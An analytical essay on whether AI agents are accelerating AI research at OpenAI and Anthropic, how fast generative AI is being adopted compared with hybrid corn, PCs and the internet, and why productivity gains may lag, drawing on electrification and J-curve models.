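OpenAI has published more numbers than Anthropic, but most describe how much work is done by its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had worked less than the humans. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

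An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's hour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that agents running at the same time each add to the total hours, and that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching rise in scientific output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown a lot.

People still direct the work, according to OpenAI's other figures. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Agents were much better at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed that kind of help.

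The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also covers how researchers divide their time, the cost of agents compared with human labour, and OpenAI's version of the ECI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

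That unevenness can slow the whole process. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If agents did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would be only five times as fast, or twenty times as fast if agents did 95%.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Employees' impressions of their own speed don't measure a lab's progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a survey from May, METR (2026) had found that people reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

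Records of code are less subjective. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic assessment, reasons in the opposite direction, from progress back to labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so for AI-driven research to double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Assuming experiments matter as much as labour, the speedup in labour would have to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the necessary speedup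 in labour might be about 10 times.

A tenfold speedup here means that every researcher does ten days of thinking, talking and coding in one, which would achieve much more than hiring nine more people. As recently as April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speedup of this kind as very unlikely. Cotra's figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but both are so rough that their agreement is weak evidence.

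Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

and R&D compute is what researchers use for trying out ideas. To double software progress with labour alone, labour has to rise 3.5-fold. If R&D compute doubles too, labour only has to double. Tadepalli argues that once AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

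In his account, AI still set off the acceleration, because it made the extra experiments worth paying for. But the loop then depends on a chip supply that software alone can't increase, and on someone being willing to pay for the chips.

### A weak loop or an explosion in 2027

In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that the help is strong enough to feed on itself. He points to the gap between benchmarks and real work and to sharply diminishing returns from impressive gains in AI, and argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Since ideas get harder to find, labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

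If the loop's strength means λ/β, which must reach 1 for A to sustain its own growth, Naam's estimate implies a value between 0.1 and 0.2. Under the formulas for steady growth, feedback would then make long-run progress only 11% to 25% faster. Naam admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have often underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. METR's data on Anthropic came out six weeks later.

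The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, read those data very differently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's estimate of the acceleration with its 80% guess and concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of their scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if it could replace those researchers with the best in the world.

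Their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had barely changed their forecasts in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave even odds at the time of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. So the new forecast depends heavily on one investigation of one company. The table shows how the 1.7 changes with METR's two uncertain inputs when AI is credited with a share of the increase above the old pace.

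| Overall pace, relative to before | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

METR would not have been surprised by any of these overall figures, and Tadepalli would put AI's share lower than the first column does. The top row would fit Naam's weak loop. The bottom-right cell would be well ahead of AI 2027.

Even if the 1.7 figure is correct, it doesn't refute Naam, because a weak loop can produce a temporary burst. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8 again, and suppose AI permanently makes human researchers ten times as productive, with no further gains. Algorithms at first improve four times as fast (10^0.6). But the faster they improve, the sooner the remaining ideas get harder, and the extra speed fades as A approaches a level 5.6 times higher than it would otherwise have reached. Progress stays faster only if AI's contribution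 keeps growing. Cotra makes the same point, and she expects that contribution to grow because each improvement in AI should speed up researchers further. She says a simple extrapolation of that compounding implies superintelligence within a year.

This makes the timing of Anthropic's gains as important as their size. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from the spring, and no other change in pace. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, though the data still cover only a year.

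### What would separate them

Anthropic's scores over the next year or two, including those for unreleased models, should be more informative than another estimate of the current speedup. If AI gave research a one-off boost, progress should slow from 29 points a year towards 15, even while staff keep using AI heavily. A strong feedback loop with r below 1 could keep the rate near 29, as long as computing power kept growing. If r is above 1, the rate should keep rising without faster growth in computing power or hiring.

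To tell the last two apart, a lab would have to publish separate figures for research labour, computing power for experiments and progress in algorithms for each generation of models, because extra compute can currently be mistaken for a stronger loop. A lab could also give the newest model to randomly chosen research teams, hold their computing budgets equal, and compare the improvements they found. That would show how much AI adds to research today, though not how fast ideas are running out. Existing tests of AI research are a poor substitute. METR (2026) complained in July that most report no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours, and that their problems often don't resemble frontier research.

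Ord warns that even good measurements over a limited period can't prove whether an explosion will continue, because the returns can change later. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern never produces infinite growth. He therefore wants labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and for later training by trial and error. METR already has some of the data needed, because Anthropic told it when each internal model became available to most employees. If the gaps between successive models shrink from months to weeks, Naam's case becomes much harder to defend. If they stay at several months, capability could still rise very fast, but not infinitely fast.

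## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic adopted AI agents quickly, but these researchers also build the agents, so they are a poor guide to how quickly others will adopt them. People often claim that AI is spreading through the rest of the economy faster than any earlier technology did. If so, adoption may be close to the upper bend of its S-curve, since the share of people or firms using AI can't exceed 100%.

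### Why adoption is S-shaped

Hybrid corn yielded more than ordinary corn, but farmers had to buy new seed every year. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the crop's spread in each American state and in smaller farming districts. This reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when the curve took off, how steep it was and where it levelled off.

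He attributed all three to profit. Adoption began late where the market looked too small for seed companies to breed a suitable hybrid. It rose faster and reached a higher ceiling where hybrids raised farmers' incomes more. Iowa's farmers went from planting hybrids on 10% of their corn land to 90% in about four years. Alabama's farmers started about a decade later and took longer. Griliches (1960) found similar curves for combine harvesters and other farm machines, with adoption rising fastest near the midpoint.

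The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised names for groups of adopters in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. If adoption dates form a bell curve, the running total of adopters forms an S-curve. Rogers called the first 2.5% innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. The boundaries are set in standard deviations from the average adoption date, so nobody can sort people into the groups reliably until they know how many will eventually adopt.

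In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, described the process with an equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Each of the rest, a fraction 1 − F, has a yearly chance of p + qF of adopting. The parameter p is the yearly chance that someone adopts without influence from other users, for instance because of an advertisement. The parameter q measures imitation, or how much the chance of adopting rises as other people adopt. If p is zero, this is the logistic equation. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day, so the curve has no S shape. Marketing researchers have found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, 9% of eventual adopters have the product after two years, 33% after five and 81% after ten.

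An S-curve can also arise without imitation. If people differ in how much a product is worth to them, with most near the average, a steadily falling price attracts a few buyers at first, then many, then the few who are left. The difference matters for AI because imitation can keep adoption growing even if the product never changes, whereas adoption driven by differences in value stops when the product stops getting cheaper or better.

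### How long earlier technologies took

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

A technology's arrival in a country is only the start of its adoption. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated the date of first use from the depth of use. They found that one curve per technology describes its spread fairly well once they shift the curve sideways for each country's delay in adoption and vertically for how intensively the country uses the technology. Over two centuries, poor countries' delays became more like those of rich countries, but the gap in depth of use grew.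 In an earlier paper, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they had found that countries differ more in depth than in timing.

Technologies also do not follow a logistic S-curve when researchers measure how much people use them, according to Comin, Hobijn and Rovito in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. For example, the share of homes with electricity levels off when every home has it, but households can go on buying appliances for decades afterwards.

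Generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) was very fast by the measure of first arrival. Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT soon after its launch, except where a government or OpenAI blocked it. But delays had been shrinking for two centuries, and Comin and Mestieri's average for the internet was already under ten years. The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, dates from 2017, so AI's delay from invention to worldwide arrival was about five years, which largely continues the earlier trend.

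The gap in depth of use between richer and poorer countries may also be recurring with AI. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, when 28.8% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in poorer ones, and the gap was still widening.

### Comparing AI with computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the best direct comparison. The researchers ran the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use, online and with people aged 18 to 64, and modelled their questions on earlier government questions about computers and the internet. In August 2024, 39% of respondents used generative AI. More than 24% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, and nearly one in nine used it every workday.

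To compare the technologies fairly, Bick, Blandin and Deming measured the spread of each from its first mass-market product. They chose the release of the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI. About 20% of people used the internet after two years, and about 20% used a PC after three. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that AI had spread faster than either technology overall, but at work only about as fast as the PC.

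AI at first spread at work about as fast as PCs had, but it has since pulled ahead there as well. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. The table shows how long the internet and generative AI took to reach half of American adults. The internet reached that point around 2000, according to the Pew Research Center, and generative AI in spring 2025, according to Bick and colleagues' survey.

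| Clock starts at | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying invention | 31 years (the ARPANET network, 1969) | 8 years (the transformer, 2017) |
| Early product | 7 years (the Mosaic web browser, 1993) | 5 years (GPT-3, 2020) |
| Mass release | 5 years (commercial internet, 1995) | 2.5 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AI is faster in every row, but its lead ranges from a factor of 1.4 to nearly 4. A sceptic could even make AI the slower of the two by starting the count with the neural networks of the 1950s. The comparison also slightly favours AI, because Pew counted people over 64, who were slow to go online, and Bick and colleagues did not.

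### Spreading through phones and networks that people already had

A bigger problem with comparing adoption speeds is that AI could build on the earlier technologies. The first IBM PC cost $1,565 without a monitor or disk drive. Early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a phone line. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices most Americans already owned, so its fast start depended partly on the earlier, slower spread of computers, phones and broadband.

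It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with other free online services, and it doesn't hold the record among them. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users after two months, which was widely reported as the fastest growth ever. Six months later, Meta's social network Threads had 100 million sign-ups in five days. Signing up isn't the same as using a service for a month, and anyone with an Instagram account could join Threads in a few taps. But this ease of joining shows how a product that needs nothing new from its users can spread extremely quickly without being especially important.

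Hybrid corn had the same advantage, since farmers could plant it in the same fields with the same equipment. Its history is a useful check on claims that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% adoption in about four years. At the pace recorded between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of American adults using generative AI would take 11 years to cover the same range, assuming a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

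That curve fits AI badly, though. Extended backwards, it implies that a tenth of adults were using generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Use rose sharply within two years of ChatGPT's launch and then grew at a steadier pace. In Bass's terms, p must have been unusually large, meaning that many people tried AI as soon as they heard about it, without waiting for their friends to try it.

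AI spread over phones and networks that already existed, so its early lead is weaker evidence that people find it unusually useful. But it did spread quickly, and the next AI product can reach the same phones, so an improvement in capability could spread to hundreds of millions of people within weeks.

### How many people use it

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now put adoption in August 2024 at 44.6%, higher than the 39% they first published. Adoption rose to 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026. It grew by 7.2 points in the three quarters after August 2024 and by the same amount in the three quarters after August 2025, and such steady growth is also typical of many S-curves near the middle.

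The newest wave, from August 2026, is the first to show a fall. That month, 60.8% of adults used generative AI, and the share of workers using it for their jobs fell from about 45% to 40.5%. Each wave covers around 3,500 workers, so sampling error should usually be no more than a couple of points, and use didn't dip the previous August. But other surveys don't show a fall. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. One odd wave isn't enough to call a plateau, especially since forecasters have often called plateaus too early.

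If AI use eventually matches internet use, which is now about 95% of American adults, adoption is nearly two-thirds of the way to its ceiling. A Bass curve that starts at ChatGPT's launch and passes through the August 2024 and May 2026 figures gives a much lower ceiling, 72% at most. But the Bass equation assumes that the set of people who will ever want AI is fixed, and that set may grow as AI products keep gaining new uses.

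Microsoft's figures suggest far more room for growth. They put American use at 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, just over half the rate Bick and colleagues found. Microsoft scales up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's population, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). That method could miss people who use AI only on their phones. Surveys could overstate use, because respondents may count a single try or an AI summary above their search results. The true figure could be anywhere between the two.

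Microsoft has the best available method for estimating AI use worldwide, although its coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported that use of generative AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% of working-age people in that quarter. It reached 18.8% in the next quarter. At that pace, half the world's working-age people would be using it in about six years. The United Arab Emirates had the highest use in the first quarter, at 70.1%. Roughly a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, so the ceiling on worldwide use is well below 100% for now, and on Microsoft's figures, current use is about a quarter of that ceiling.

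### How many firms use it

The US Census Bureau sends a short survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. When it first asked about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. Then the Bureau changed its question from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to between 17% and 18%. The jump came from firms that were already using AI for things like marketing and bookkeeping, which the old question left out.

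The series since that change, tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that firms now have to say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name seems to have made little difference, as the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

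Firms are adopting AI at an increasing pace. The share using AI rose by 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks of the series and by 4.8 points in the next 24. Growth on a logistic curve speeds up only below the halfway point, so the ceiling should be at least 49%. This estimate is rough because individual survey results vary randomly by about a point. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that around the turn of the year firms expected use to reach 22% within six months. By late July it had reached 21.8%.

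The same survey produced a false plateau in 2025. Willison recalls a chart from the investment firm Apollo that showed use at companies with 250 or more employees peaking at around 14% in July and then falling to 12%. Under the broader question, use at these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Other surveys of firms give very different levels.

| Who answered or paid | Share using AI |
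|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes, November 2026 (Census Bureau) | 25% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, October 2026 (Census Bureau) | 41% |
| EU firms with at least ten employees, 2025 (Eurostat) | 20% |
| US businesses in payment data, September 2026 (FRED Blog) | over 50% |
| Executives' firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |

The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three American surveys of AI "adoption", which produced figures of about 18%, 41% and 78%. Much of the variation between estimates comes from who is in the sample. Most American businesses are tiny, so counting a two-person roofing company the same as a bank gives a low figure. The Census working paper found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of the employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) relies on payments by customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company,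 who are unlikely to be typical. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of firms put Europe ahead of the United States, while surveys of workers put it behind. One possible reason is that employees can use AI without their managers counting it. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers use AI more where firms actively encourage it.

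Firms are therefore earlier on their adoption curve than American adults. If nearly all firms eventually use AI, as nearly all now use computers, the Census series is about a quarter of the way to its ceiling. At its recent pace, it would go from 10% to 90% in about nine years. That is fast for a business technology, but slower than the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa.

### How much they use it

In most of these figures, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as an adopter. The share of Americans who qualify falls quickly as the definition gets stricter.

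| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work last week | 39.2% | second quarter of 2026 |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 19% | August 2026 |
| Work hours spent using it | 5.3% | August 2026 |

Other surveys show a similar drop. In a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees, half used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

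Dividing 5.3% of hours by 40.5% of workers gives about 13%, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week for the average user. Until this summer that figure was growing slowly. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew from 28.2% to 39.2% between 2024 and mid-2026, a rise of 39%, while AI-assisted hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of the total, or 54%. Hours per weekly user therefore rose by only about 11%, and most of the growth came from new users. (The new users were probably lighter ones, so the people who had started earlier may have increased their use by more than that.)

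The share of work tasks that AI helps with is harder to measure, because the US Labor Department lists about 2,000 tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), also by Bick, Blandin and Deming, limited the list to the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation. Workers said which ones they performed, and then which ones AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

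They call the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. The highest share was 61.3%, for reading documents for technical information. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everyone uses it, but for different parts of the job.

AI use has a lot of room to grow, even without better AI. The type of work people do is a poor predictor of whether they use AI, so most occupations include both users and non-users doing much the same job. Workers with at least six months' experience use it for more tasks. Other gaps may last longer. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61% that a standard measure of their tasks predicts, probably because they handle sensitive records. Workers reported no AI use for driving trucks or collecting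 specimens from patients.

The claim of unprecedented speed is hardest to test for intensity of use, because the US government's 1984 survey asked workers whether they used a computer, not how many hours they used it. No one knows what share of work hours will eventually involve AI, either. If it is half, the current 5.3% is about a tenth of the way there.

The hours people spend using AI also don't include the time their agents work unattended, which can exceed the users' own working hours. Demand for computing power to run models was growing about tenfold a year, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, while the share of American adults using generative AI grew by only about a fifth in the year to May 2026. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's finding that the number of users of earlier technologies follows something like an S-curve, but the amount of use doesn't, seems to hold for AI too.

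## Why economic gains may arrive late

People can use a technology more every year without producing much more with it. By 1919, electric motors supplied just over half the power that drove machines in American factories, yet output per hour of work had grown more slowly from 1909 to 1919 than from 1899 to 1909. It then rose by more than 70% from 1919 to 1929.

The economic historian Paul David made this episode famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

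### Forty years of electric motors

Before electricity, a typical factory had a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this power source turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

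Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept almost everything else, including the shafts and belts, so in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. From the later 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last step, called unit drive, was to give every machine its own motor.

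Unit drive made the shafts unnecessary, which mattered more than the energy savings. Factories could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Buildings could have a single storey and lighter walls because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. Managers could also stop one department for changes while the others kept running.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why most of the gains from electrifying factories came only in the 1920s. The old factories still worked, so it didn't pay to scrap them. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only during the First World War. Then the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around electric motors from the start.

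The table gives yearly growth in American manufacturing, calculated from the indexes that Devine reproduces.

| Decade | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 1.4% | −1.0% |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6% | 4.3% |

In the 1920s, factories raised their output by 64% with 5% fewer working hours and 8% more capital. Economists call this kind of gain total factor productivity (TFP) growth, meaning growth in output that extra labour and capital can't account for. David and Wright estimate that TFP grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after three decades below 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain it.

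Electricity wasn't the only cause of the gains, though. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. But output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that had electrified most, which is hard to explain by wages alone.

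Electric motors were good enough for many factories by the 1890s. Even an accurate chart of their power or efficiency wouldn't have helped anyone predict the surge after 1919, because the timing depended on the age of factory buildings, the price of electricity and the cost of borrowing.

### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for decades by then, and American productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s. This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

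The productivity gains from computers began in about 1995. According to figures in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), American TFP grew by 1.6% a year from 1995 to 2004. David had published his paper five years before the rise began, so he wasn't explaining it in hindsight. But from 2005 to 2017 growth fell to 0.4% a year, even though computers kept improving. The gains from electrification also came late but lasted longer, helping to start a period of fast growth that continued into the 1970s.

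### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled the delay. They argue that a general-purpose technology is of little use until firms have redesigned their processes, trained their staff and organised their data. This work is an investment because it brings returns for years, but accountants mostly record it as a cost, and national statistics don't count most of what it creates as output. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are building these hidden assets, and too high later, when the assets help produce goods that the statistics do count. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

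Suppose a firm has ten people who each bring in $100,000 of sales a year. Over three years, some of them stop making things to sell and instead redesign how the firm works so that it can use AI. The redesign costs the firm $500,000 in lost sales, and raises sales by a tenth from year 4.

| Year | Staff building the new process | Sales | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
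| 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | $800,000 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | $800,000 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | $900,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onwards | 0 | $1,100,000 | 110 | 105 |

The corrected column counts the new process as output while staff are building it. From year 4 it subtracts $50,000 a year, a 10% charge for using a $500,000 asset. The firm's actual productivity rises by 5%, but its measured productivity falls by a fifth and then rises by more than a third.

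Measured productivity already improves in year 3, when the new process isn't yet in use, simply because the firm is spending less time on building it. This is the model's general condition. For one kind of investment, it can be written as

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

where s is visible investment as a share of output, m is the hidden investment that goes with each visible dollar, g_I is the growth rate of the investment and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. Measured growth is too low when investment grows faster than the capital stock and too high when it grows more slowly. Suppose visible investment is 2% of output, each dollar brings $5 of hidden investment, and investment grows by 20% a year while capital grows by 5%. Measured growth is then 1.5 percentage points too low. If investment later stops growing while capital still grows by 5%, measured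 growth is half a point too high. Once the two rates are equal, the error disappears, even if the hidden investment is enormous.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated m from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its hidden assets. Earlier research had found about $12 of market value for every dollar of computer capital, though with a wide margin of error. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), estimates that American TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed, once hidden investment related to computers and software is counted. If nearly all of this built up after 1990, the official figures understated TFP growth by a little over half a percentage point a year. In the 2018 draft, they found almost no error from research and development, because firms had been increasing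 that spending at a steady pace for decades.

The method relies on investors being right. In the example, if the new process had turned out to be useless, the firm would have wasted $500,000 and the measured figures would have been correct. Share prices in a bubble would make such waste look like hidden capital, so the method is least reliable during a stock market boom like the current one.

### AI in American factories

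Kristina McElheran and her colleagues looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a compulsory survey of factories about their use of AI in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI. The survey asked about six tasks, such as quality control and maintenance, and about specific technologies, such as machine vision. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how intensively each plant used AI. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017 to compare each firm with its own past.

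*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports early productivity losses at plants using AI. A plant one standard deviation higher on its AI index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than an otherwise similar plant. A second method, meant to separate the effect of AI from the kind of plant that chooses it, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to marginal adopters, whose decision depended on whether the plant had the right skills, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Because the estimate is so large, its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

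Plants that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the losses mostly reflect real disruption rather than measurement error. This makes their J-curve different from the one in the model. Productivity fell in these factories because the new systems interfered with the old ones, whereas in the small firm above it only seems to fall, because staff are building something valuable that nobody counts.

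Younger businesses coped better. Among young plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Startups that aimed to grow did especially well. Older plants suffered most of the losses, and about half of their loss came from dropping management routines that had worked, such as regular reviews of production targets. Plants of all ages that used AI increased their employment by 0.8%, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs.

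This is the best direct evidence of a J-curve for AI, but the evidence for the later gains is weaker than the evidence for the early losses. The growth figures cover only businesses that survived, so they leave out firms that closed without ever gaining from AI. The researchers don't know what year each plant adopted AI and can't say when the gains overtake the losses. The data also predate ChatGPT. The dip may be shallower for generative AI, because an office can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a production line. But firms that change as little as the mills with one big motor may also gain little.

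### The productivity figures of 2026

American output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, a good rate by recent standards. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity. It excludes growth from giving workers more equipment or from working existing staff and machines harder, and it grew by only 0.07%. A single year of this data is noisy, but it does not support the claim that AI has already made the economy more efficient.

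AI could have raised productivity only slightly so far. American workers spend about 5% of their working hours using AI. If it makes them a quarter faster in those hours, output per hour across the economy is a little over 1% higher than it would be without AI. Over the four years since ChatGPT came out, that is about 0.3% a year, too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity growth.

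Building AI also raises GDP, and that increase is easy to confuse with the gains from using AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Fortune (2025) reported his caveat that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have brought perhaps half as much growth from other parts of the economy.

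Imports shrink the effect further. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70 and GDP rises by only $30. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that, for this reason, the 2025 investment boom raised demand much more than it raised GDP.

The 92% therefore overstates what the boom added to growth, because it doesn't subtract imports or account for what would have happened without the boom. It also doesn't measure what AI does for the firms that use it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it.

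### What would count against a J-curve

The J-curve is consistent with both flat and rising productivity, so a proponent could answer any disappointing figure by saying that the economy is still in the dip.

Anyone who can freely choose m, the dollars of hidden investment that come with each visible dollar, can use the formula to explain away almost any result. If s is Furman's 4% of GDP and the investment grows 15 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock, an m of 2 makes measured growth 1.2 points too low. An m of 10 makes it 6 points too low, which would mean that the American economy is booming without the statistics showing it.

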